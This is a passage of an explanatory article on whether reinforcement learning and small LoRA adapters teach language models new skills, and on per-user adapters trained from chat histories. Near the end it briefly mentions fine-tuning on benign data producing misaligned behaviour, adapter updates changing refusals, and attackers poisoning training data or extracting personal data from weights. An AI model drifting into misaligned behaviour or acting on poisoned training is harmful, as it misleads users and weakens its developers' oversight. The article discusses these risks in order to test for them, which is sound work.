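| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed an adapter 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a model learning from written solutions has to imitate all their wording, most of which has nothing to do with getting the right answer. A reward carries far less information, but all of it is about the answer.

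An adapter of 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, can't contain a method for solving word problems, so most of the method must already have been in the original weights. Finding those numbers still took about 90,000 attempts, since the model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each problem on every pass.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six sets of maths questions. They took the scores for the untrained model and for full fine-tuning from another team's report.

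| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 numbers gave two thirds of the improvement that came from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87%. The AIME score rose from 3.3% to 16%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the model solved about four more.

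The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here and 76% in the earlier experiment, so the gains from the two experiments shouldn't be mixed. Measured from 88.2%, training 13 numbers adds less than four points, not 15. The paper doesn't explain the 12-point difference between the baselines, which involves no training, but a different prompt or a different way of extracting the final answer could account for it. If so, part of the 15-point gain may come from the model learning to answer in the form the test expected.

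Small adapters worked better on larger models. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 16 trained numbers gave only 29% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen had seen similar problems in its original training. If so, the fine-tuning is better described as eliciting a skill Qwen already had than as adding a new one.

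Morris and colleagues theorise that the knowledge was already in the model and "only the *style* has to change". The model may have learned to write longer answers, which is known to help with maths. Raschka had described memory as a matter of style and adapters as the way to add capabilities, but Morris and colleagues suspect that their adapter changed only style. Their theory is plausible, but the paper reports average accuracy, not how often the untrained model would succeed if given many attempts, which would test the theory more directly. The experiments also cover only maths, and an adapter of 13 numbers is unlikely to hold facts such as a company's product codes.

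### Twenty-nine worked solutions

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) limited the number of training examples instead. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This brought out much of the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning ability. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion models improved slightly or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples fell.

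A rank-1 adapter, which has 0.03% as many trainable numbers as full fine-tuning, also produced large gains at 32 billion parameters, so larger models probably don't improve more just because they have more weights to train. The researchers conclude that the ability may already be partly latent in larger models. Twenty-nine examples seem too few to teach competition maths from scratch. But a larger model may also learn more from each example, and this experiment can't distinguish that from already having the ability.

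The 7-billion-parameter model that gained little from 29 solutions is similar to the one that TinyLoRA improved with 13 numbers. So a failed attempt at elicitation doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because the training method may have been unsuitable.

### The case that reinforcement learning only amplifies

Whether reinforcement learning ever adds an ability has been in dispute since Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems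 solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded approaches more likely and others less likely, and some of those others may have been the model's only way to solve a rare type of problem. Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions of the model trained this way, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

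The usual training method gives a reason to expect this. It samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt by

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. Rewards therefore help least on the problems the model is worst at. With groups of eight attempts, a problem the model solves 2% of the time produces at least one success in 15% of groups, while one it solves 0.1% of the time does so in only 0.8%.

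Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same maths questions, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies existing abilities while supervised fine-tuning replaces old skills with new ones. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Reinforcement learning raised the model's MATH-500 score from 35% to 40%, and three passes of supervised fine-tuning raised it to 42%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered an instruction-following score from 68% to 33%, but reinforcement learning also lowered it, to 47%. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was about 50 times higher, which the researchers acknowledge as a confound. Benchmark scores and the distance a model moves from its starting point are also only indirect evidence of whether a skill is new.

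*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* has stronger evidence for a similar distinction. The researchers tried to reproduce the effect of training by intervening inside the base model, pushing it toward existing behaviours when they seemed useful. This recovered about 76% of the gap between base models and models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for distilled models, which had learned from another model's solutions. On this account, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its existing ways of reasoning, and distillation adds new ones.

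Zhang and colleagues used an even simpler intervention. Reinforcement learning had raised their model's single-attempt accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", so they forced the untrained model to begin with the same word. Accuracy rose to 13.2%, about 35% of the improvement from training. This is a striking effect for one word, but it may be fragile, since "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Accuracy fell to 4.5% when they forced the untrained model to write "Wait" at fixed points to imitate how the trained model checks its work.

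In another condition, the untrained model wrote the answer but had to use the trained model's token wherever their top choices for the next token differed. This happened at only 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. But 4% of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, so the untrained model got a lot of help. At 256 attempts, the trained model scored 61.4% and the untrained model 61.6%. The mixture scored 67.5%, clearly better than the trained model but not significantly better than the untrained one. The researchers don't take this as proof that reinforcement learning created new ways of reasoning.

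### New skills from old parts

The benchmarks in these studies are largely problems that a base model can already solve sometimes, so a new skill has little room to show up. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, call this the "reranking illusion" and built a test to avoid it. They invented 25 functions that transform text and gave them meaningless names, so no model could know them beforehand. If func_15 removed vowels and func_16 reversed a string, for example, then func_16(func_15("memory")) would be "yrmm".

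Researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of functions individually. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, without showing it worked solutions, and tested it on functions it had never seen combined. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. The 5% average could include some problems the model already solved fairly often, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, also rose substantially on problems where it had been near zero.

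The model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems that combined three or more. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the two-function problems never got above 2.6% accuracy on three-function problems. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had already learned the game's basic steps.

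Other studies also found that practising the parts isn't enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked individual solution structures in Countdown and found that models could handle more numbers, and differently shaped calculations, than they had seen in training.

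The strongest evidence about what a model knew beforehand comes from training one from scratch. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, trained a transformer only on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then enabled it to solve problems that the earlier version rarely solved, even with far more attempts. The model began to merge several replacements into one valid step and reused these shortcuts on later problems. They found that this happened only if the original training had taught the model the simple replacements and also organised them into usable procedures.

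### The dispute in late 2026

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used rank-64 LoRA adapters to train a small Qwen model on arithmetic with disguised numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version learned only to work forward through the operations, one learned only to work backward, and one learned both but picked between them at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then brought the version with both methods to at least 95%, while the forward-only version levelled off at around 60% and the backward-only version at around 50%.

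So reinforcement learning taught the model which method to use but didn't add a method it lacked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw their model get better at chaining steps together. They count this as improving an existing strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues would call it a new skill. That question doesn't need to be settled to find out whether the system can now complete a task.

Experimental results also conflict. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write short programs that transform a grid, using 119 built-in operations. Before training, the models solved none of the problems in 64 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on 250 programs that required two operations raised the share of problems solved to 33.6%. Reinforcement learning on a model that had seen only single operations left it at zero. When the model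 had already learned to combine two operations, reinforcement learning added 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256, and it didn't extend the skill to three or four operations.

Yuan's models did extend their skill to longer combinations. The tasks may explain the difference. Yuan's problems name the functions to apply, as in func_16(func_15(x)), while Ma and Anand's models had to work out which operations would produce the grid. With 119 operations there are up to about 14,000 ordered pairs but 1.7 million ordered triples, so a model trying combinations of three would very rarely earn a reward. This explanation is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

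One way around the missing reward is to supply a few examples from outside. Cai and colleagues first ran each model 256 times on every training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base model's, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the gain came from combining the teacher's solutions with reinforcement learning, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone could have produced it. ProRL, a 2025 project that Zhang and colleagues cite as part of the debate, is the best-known argument that it can, with much longer training.

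In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the question as open. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable on ordinary maths problems, but that it can also teach a model to combine skills it already has in new ways if the problems require it and some early attempts succeed. When no attempt succeeds, examples from a person or a stronger model are more likely to help. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and training runs far smaller than those at the leading companies, so they don't establish the limit of what reinforcement learning can teach.

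### A checklist for calling a skill new

A company that wants to claim a new skill for its adapter should be able to answer these questions.

1. Are the test problems really new? They should differ from the training material in more than their wording or numbers.
2. Can a model get them right without the skill? Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable, and so are problems with a shortcut. Flipping a grid both horizontally and vertically looks like two operations, but it is the same as a half turn, and Ma and Anand had to filter out such cases.
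3. Did the original model get a fair chance? It should have clear instructions, worked examples, the expected answer format and as much room to write as the adapted model. It is also worth trying the adapted model's usual opening words.
4. How many times did the original model try? With no success in 1,000 attempts, its success rate on a problem could still be 0.3%. If the adapted model succeeds 80% of the time, that is a huge improvement, but the company shouldn't call the original rate zero.
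5. Does the reasoning hold up? Someone should read the original model's rare successes, in case they were lucky, and a sample of the adapted model's answers for the same reason.
6. Could much less training have done it? If 30 examples or a very small adapter gives most of the gain, the ability was probably there already. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't.
7. Which problems changed? An average can rise because the model has become more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. The company should separately count the problems that the original model never solved and the adapted model now solves repeatedly.
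8. How far does the skill extend? If the adapter was trained on two-step problems, the test should include three-step problems and, if possible, a different subject that uses the same skill.
9. Does the claim include its conditions? "The adapter taught the model to write our reports" is too vague to check. A better version would be "The adapted model solved 40 of 50 new problems on the first attempt, and the original failed all 50 in 1,000 attempts each, with the best prompt we could find."

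## Giving each user an adapter of their own

Training an adapter can give a model a skill if the training material contains that skill. A person's chat history is less promising material than a set of solved problems, because it consists of questions, corrections, details about a job or household, and many sentences in the person's own style. Several researchers have trained LoRA adapters on such histories so that an assistant has information about its user without needing notes in its prompt. They have mostly measured how much the adapted model recalls and how well it imitates the user, rather than whether it can do harder work.

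### From a day's conversations to an adapter

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a daily cycle. During the day, the assistant keeps new information in its context. Overnight, the system trains an adapter on the day's conversations, and the assistant starts the next morning with an empty context.

1. The system collects the conversations. For the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten long conversations about software projects, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens, and three follow-up conversations for each project.
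2. A model reflects on them. Claude read the transcripts three times and listed what was worth keeping, such as where the project enforces its rate limits, or that the user wants only the requested code changed. This produced about 920 facts per project.
3. The model writes training examples. For each fact, Claude wrote 20 short exchanges in which a user asks something and the assistant uses the fact correctly. The three readings often recorded the same fact in different words, so most facts appeared in 40 to 60 exchanges. Each project had about 18,000 exchanges.
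4. The system trains the adapter. This one had rank 16, covered the attention layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and went through the exchanges eight times.
5. Someone tests the adapted model with an empty context. Here Claude graded the answers to 1,146 questions about the original ten conversations.
6. When the user next sends a request, the server or laptop loads the user's adapter alongside the shared model. The experiment stopped before this step.

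Dennis and colleagues compared the adapter with compaction, which coding agents use to replace a conversation with a summary when their context fills up. In the experiment, each summary was a sixth as long as the text it replaced, and a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens followed it. The table shows the share of correct answers after three rounds.

| What the model had | Working preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
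|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Summary and newest conversation | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter, empty context | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Original conversation in full | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

With nothing in its context, the adapted model answered 80.4% of the questions and the original model 11.8%, so the training did put information into the weights. The adapter worked best for preferences about how the assistant should behave. It fell furthest short of giving the model the full conversation on corrections, such as which function to use after an earlier attempt failed. Corrections are the closest of the three categories to a skill, but the grader checked only whether each answer contained the expected information, not whether a program ran.

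One of the corrections is also false. The conversations taught the model that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new(), but it does. Claude made the mistake when it wrote the conversation, the reflection step recorded it as a lesson, and the test then counted it as knowledge worth keeping.

The study did not test the most obvious alternative to the adapter, which is to give the model the list of about 920 facts that the system had by the end of the reflection step. At 40 tokens each, the list would be roughly 37,000 tokens, little more than half of what the model read in the compaction condition. The study also did not test a search of the transcripts. The result is good evidence that training beats repeated summarising, but well-kept notes might have done as well as the adapter, or better.

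They also found that average loss was a bad guide to when to stop training. It was lowest after the third pass through the exchanges, while accuracy kept improving until the eighth. The model had come to give a few tokens almost no probability, which raised the average loss but didn't hurt accuracy, because the grader accepted different wordings. The median loss followed accuracy almost exactly.

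### Teaching an adapter to answer "no"

*On the Way to LLM Personalization* (Magister, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes PLUM, a method developed at Apple and the University of Cambridge. PLUM trains the model on one conversation at a time and then discards the conversation, so the system doesn't have to store a history. The model writes questions and answers about each conversation, as well as questions about related topics that never came up, to which the answer is "no". Without the "no" questions, the model answered "yes" to everything.

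Every training example begins with the same instructions, and with the usual loss the model mostly learned to predict those. PLUM therefore gives the rest of the example ten times as much weight:

L = H(instructions) + 10 × H(question and answer)

H is the ordinary loss on that part of the text. The change raised accuracy from 41% to 81.5% on a test of 200 questions about 100 conversations. The answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest.

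| Method, with Llama 3 8B | "Yes" questions | "No" questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| PLUM | 71% | 92% | 81.5% |
| Search of PLUM's training questions | 73% | 94% | 83.5% |
| Search of the conversations | 84% | 89% | 86.5% |
| Correct conversation placed in the context | 100% | 79% | 89.5% |

With only 200 questions, a gap of two to five points between PLUM and retrieval could be chance. PLUM's 81.5% was also the highest score among at least 21 variants that the researchers tested on these questions, so PLUM would probably score lower on new ones. Some variants failed badly. With 20 passes through each conversation instead of ten, the model began to write incoherent sentences and scored zero.

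The test is also narrow. Each conversation was a single question and answer on a general topic, and the model only had to tell whether it had discussed something with the user. This ability could stop an assistant from explaining the same thing twice, but it doesn't require knowing anything about the user. The model's scores on common benchmarks mostly fell by up to two points.

PLUM did much worse, with 55% accuracy, when a larger Llama model wrote the questions and answers. Back and colleagues had found the opposite with research papers, where questions from a stronger model helped. Magister and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from its own wording, because it has already learned the content and has to store only that the topic came up. The research papers contained new information, so the quality of the questions would have mattered more. A company that trains on its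 users' histories will have both familiar and new material, so it should try questions written by the model itself and by a stronger one.

### Per-user adapters against retrieval

In 2024, Tan and colleagues proposed OPPU, which trains a separate adapter on each user's raw history. They tested it on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting how many stars someone will give a product, and it did better than methods that only add text to the prompt. Salemi and Zamani, also in 2024, got a much less favourable result on the same benchmark. Compared with a model without personalisation, retrieval improved performance by 14.9% on average, separate adapters by 1.1%, and the two together by 16.0%. Adapters helped more when a user had a longer history. Tan and colleagues had tested the most active users, which may explain part of the disagreement.

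An average over such tasks can hide that the two methods are good at different things. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Youwang Deng, therefore tests style and facts separately.

For style, Deng used stories by 50 authors from WritingPrompts, a collection of short fiction from an online forum. An adapter trained on an author's stories improved the model's prediction of that author's other writing by 0.473 nats per token, while retrieval improved it by 0.060. A nat is a unit of log-probability, so a gain of 0.473 means the model typically gave the author's actual next token 1.6 times as much probability as before (e^0.473), compared with 1.06 times for retrieval. The adapter did better for all 50 authors.

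The difference was less clear when other models compared finished passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the adapter's version in about 60% of 750 pairs, but Amazon's Nova Premier chose it in 46%. So the adapter made the model much better at predicting an author's words without reliably making the model's own stories more convincing.

For facts, Deng asked twelve questions about each of 50 invented users. Half were about something in the user's history, such as the city where they live. The rest were about something the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy, and the right answer was that it hadn't come up.

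| Method, with Qwen3-4B | Recalls a fact that is there | Denies a fact that isn't |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with an instruction to deny what wasn't discussed | 70.7% | 53.3% |
| Retrieval, with the same instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |

Without the instruction, the adapted model almost always invented an answer when it had none. A search that finds nothing relevant gives a model some evidence that the user never mentioned the subject, but an adapter gives it none. An assistant that plans meals or books travel could therefore act on an allergy or an address that the user never gave.

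But retrieval's 99% on absent facts overstates its accuracy, since a system that denied everything would score 100% on them. Retrieval missed nearly two thirds of the facts that were in the history. With the same instruction, retrieval got 67% of all the questions right and the adapter got 62%, so they differed more in the kind of mistakes they made than in the number.

The recall figures are also uncertain. The preprint's introduction gives 56.3% for the adapter, but its table of results gives 73.7%, without explaining the difference. In a later experiment, Deng switched off part of each adapter, starting from a third recall figure of 42.0%. Removing the changes to one kind of attention matrix in layers 21 to 35 raised correct denials from 40.3% to 73.3% but lowered recall to 22.3%. Removing the same kind of change from earlier layers had little effect. If this result holds, the weights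 that store the user's real facts are also largely responsible for the invented ones.

Better training might reduce the inventions. Each history was only about 3,000 characters long, and Deng trained a large rank-128 adapter on it for 20 passes, which encourages memorisation. PLUM, whose training included questions with the answer "no", got 92% of its "no" questions right. The two tests used different models and questions, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the choice of training examples is part of the problem. A 3,000-character history doesn't need an adapter, though, because the whole text would take up fewer than 1,000 tokens of context.

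The style result didn't carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, where the adapter's advantage over retrieval shrank from 0.413 nats per token to 0.003 and its trouble with absent facts got worse. Deng suspects that Llama's heavier training as an assistant leaves less room for an adapter to change its style. But the models also differ in size and original training data, so the cause is still uncertain.

The adapters correctly predicted only 31.5% of real product ratings from LaMP, whereas always guessing the most common rating would have got 59.5% right. About a fifth of their outputs weren't valid ratings, and many of these were fractions such as "4/5". Deng reports that accuracy rose to 100% once the software allowed only the digits 1 to 5, and concludes that the adapters had only stopped following the required format. But correcting every invalid output could raise accuracy to 52% at most. Predicting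 every rating correctly would also be extraordinary, so an error in the test seems more likely.

These results complicate Raschka's division between memory and adapters. Deng's adapters worked best for style, and Dennis and colleagues' adapters retained preferences better than corrections. Weights, like a memory, can end up holding mostly style because that is most of what goes into them. An adapter trained on someone's stories learns a voice, but to learn a skill it would need examples of tasks that went well or a way to score its own attempts. An ordinary chat history contains little of either.

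An assistant could use an adapter for the user's voice and retrieval for facts, but it would then need to decide which to rely on for each question. Deng found that a small classifier could identify the kind of question from its wording alone, with about 89% accuracy, and that choosing this way worked better than choosing by the model's confidence in its answers.

### One update after another

An assistant that learns from its user every night has to keep what it learned the night before. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tested this in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, using three models small enough for a laptop. They trained one adapter on three tasks in turn: classifying statements about interest rates, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. They used 500 examples of each and did not repeat earlier ones. The tasks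 stand in for a user's changing needs, since the study used no personal data. The table shows average accuracy on all three tasks, with starting figures calculated from the gains the researchers report.

| Model | Before training | After interest rates | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 53.7% | 57.8% | 48.5% |
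| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 52.2% | 43.8% | 32.0% |

Training Gemma on science lowered its accuracy on interest rates from 55% to 31%. Identical training caused no such drop in Qwen, so a procedure that is safe for one model may damage another.

Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the intermediate steps they needed. Paula and colleagues don't test this explanation. It would be easy to repeat the mistake of training on bare answers with personal data, because a user who often asks for just the answer would supply this kind of example.

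The researchers also looked for a cheap warning sign. After each update, they gave the model a fixed set of prompts and measured how far its next-token probabilities had moved from those of the original model:

drift = average of KL( updated model ‖ original model )

Across 18 updated versions, those that drifted more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.68). The correlation was strong when arithmetic came last (−0.85) and weak when it came first (−0.29). A sudden jump in drift is therefore a good reason to investigate, but low drift isn't enough to approve an update.

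*RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, also uses drift to explain why some kinds of training cause less forgetting. They found that, at equal performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's.

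Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts (on-policy training), so the model tends to settle on a way of solving the task that is close to its existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers someone supplies, which can require a much larger change if the model was unlikely to write those answers itself.

This helps only partly with a personal adapter. The model will produce some answers in the right tone by itself, and the user can reward those. But it won't guess the name of her employer, so someone has to supply it. One compromise is context distillation on answers that the model writes itself, where the teacher is a copy of the model that has the user's notes in its context. This keeps the training close to what the model already writes.

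In *Guardian Angels*, a long proposal for personal models, the independent writer Gwern (2025) considers forgetting largely solved, provided the model is large and each update mixes in a small share of old material. The results for Gemma don't contradict this, because Paula and colleagues used tiny models and mixed in no old material. Magister and colleagues saw no sign of catastrophic forgetting over 100 conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model, although its accuracy swung widely during them. None of these experiments included anywhere near a year of nightly updates.

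Dennis and colleagues avoided the problem by training a new adapter each time on the facts from all the conversations so far. Accuracy stayed at 80% to 82% as the projects grew, but training takes longer as conversations accumulate. Training on four conversations took 1.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 8.2 hours on a high-end consumer graphics card. If the time rises in proportion to the material, an A100 running eight hours a night could train on about 21 conversations of this length, which a busy programmer might produce in a month.

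### Training, storing and deleting

Storing and running the adapters is the easy part. The adapter Dennis and colleagues trained has about 10 million numbers, or 20 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a million users would take up 20 terabytes, and the shared model another 15 gigabytes. A server can process several users' requests together by running the shared weights once for the whole group and applying each person's two thin matrices separately. It can't do this if the adapters are merged into the model, because each user then needs a full copy of the model. Keeping the adapters separate adds some delay, since the server has to fetch the right one before it can answer and do extra calculations.

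Training costs far more. Dennis and colleagues estimate about $5 per user per night in rented computing and fees for Claude, or $150 a month, more than seven times the price of a $20 subscription. The adapter saves the cost of reading notes, but this saving is small for most people. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading a 4,000-token profile costs 0.4 cents, so $5 would pay for 1,250 readings. A team whose questions each require 100,000 tokens of documents would break even at 50 questions a day. Training less often or using a network that turns documents directly into adapters would lower the cost.

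Switching to a new base model adds another expense, because an adapter normally works only with the model it was trained on. *Heirloom* (2026) addresses this problem for phones, where personalisation has to carry over from one model generation to the next. It cites several earlier attempts to move adapters between models, including PortLLM and LoRASuite. A company that has kept the source conversations can instead train a new adapter, at the full cost of training.

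Separate adapters make it fairly simple to delete all of a user's data. The company deletes that user's adapter file, any backups, and the conversations and training examples used to make it. This is an advantage over training one shared model on everyone's chats.

Deleting one fact is much harder. If the baker asks her assistant to forget where she works, the company can't just delete a line of text. Her employer's name may have appeared in 50 training exchanges, and its effects are spread over millions of numbers in the adapter. Training the adapter to deny knowing the name could hide it without removing it. The dependable method is to delete the fact from the conversations, the extracted list and the training examples, then train again from the original model. PLUM discards each conversation after learning from it, which protects privacy in one way, but a company that followed its method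 would have nothing to retrain on when a user wanted a fact corrected or forgotten.

Magister and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to extract personal information from an adapter's weights. Dennis and colleagues argue that their approach has a privacy advantage because training happens on the user's own computer. In their experiment, however, they used Claude, an outside service, to extract the facts and write the training examples, and that service would receive every conversation. They haven't yet shown that a local model could do this well enough.

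### Tests to repeat after each update

A text memory doesn't change the weights the developer tested, but every new adapter creates a slightly different model. Training adapters nightly for a million users would produce a million new models each day. Dennis and colleagues did not measure whether their adapters changed what the model refuses to do or how well it performs on general tasks. They recommend a standard check of each adapter before anyone relies on it.

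Such a check needs at least four sets of questions, all new to the adapter:

- facts in the user's history, including some from the earliest conversations
- facts the user never mentioned, which the model should say it doesn't know
- ordinary tasks with right and wrong answers, which the original model also attempts
- harmful requests the original model refuses, mixed with harmless ones that look similar

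The test includes harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would pass a test of only harmful ones. If an update fails, the system can go back to the previous adapter. But with nightly updates, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would give about 18 false alarms a year for each user, so the system should run a second test before discarding an update.

Refusals need testing even when the training data looks harmless. Gwern cites a report that fine-tuning on only helpful answers can produce misaligned behaviour elsewhere. A user's history could also teach the wrong lesson, for example if the user repeatedly tells the assistant to skip its warnings.

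### Three bets on personal models

Engram, founded by Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, is starting with teams because they accumulate more documents than individuals and keep them better organised. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the founders named Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners. The company uses several kinds of adapter, including LoRA and trained prefixes, and works mostly with open models because it needs access to the weights. Biderman expects the method to give customers abilities on their own specialised tasks three to six months before general models have them, as well as cutting token use by up to a factor of 100.

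These are two separate claims. A customer could test the first by counting tokens and correct answers with the adapter, then comparing both counts with those from a good search of the same documents. The second is about capability, so testing it requires tasks that the original model fails even with the relevant documents and instructions in its context. Biderman acknowledged that constantly changing facts are hard to put into weights, and that training on a customer's data without destroying the model is "pretty hard".

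First Person Labs wants to do something similar for individuals. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that the startup, then seven months old, thinks models can become more personal than ChatGPT's memory or Claude Code's notes make them. To support that claim, the startup would have to compare its product with the same model given a well-written profile of the user, since beating the model with no memory would be too easy.

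The most ambitious plan is Gwern's "guardian angel", a model trained to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences so that it could direct other AI agents on that person's behalf and screen incoming messages for scams. It would update its weights continuously as new text came in. It would also interview its user, because people's everyday writing rarely covers the unusual choices that reveal most about their values. Gwern would begin with LoRA and move to full fine-tuning if billions of tokens of personal and synthetic text used up the adapter's capacity.

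Gwern, like Genewein and colleagues, thinks a prompt mainly selects among things a model has already learned, which is one argument against relying on context. Another is Gwern's experience that putting 100,000 tokens of Gwern's own writing into a chatbot's context doesn't make it write like Gwern. Gwern blames the way companies train chatbots to have one fixed personality. Deng's result with Llama suggests that this training might also make an adapter less effective.

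Gwern also concedes that models learn less from fine-tuning on a text than from reading it in context, and that fine-tuning can fail to teach them negations. To address this, Gwern suggests having the model analyse, compare and rephrase the material before training on it, much as Dennis and colleagues did with their 20 exchanges per fact.

Security would be hard to test. Gwern expects a model built around one person to resist malicious instructions, because obeying a stranger would make no sense for it. But a model that has learned someone's values could still misread a convincing message, and an attacker who got false material into the training data might influence it for months.

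How well a model predicts its user is easier to measure. A reply to Gwern, *screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, suggests recording the screens of people who haven't published much. The model would see part of a browsing session it hadn't trained on, such as ten tweets, and predict how the user would react. Running the same test with a written profile in the model's context instead of the adapter would show whether the adapter had learned anything about the person that the profile missed.
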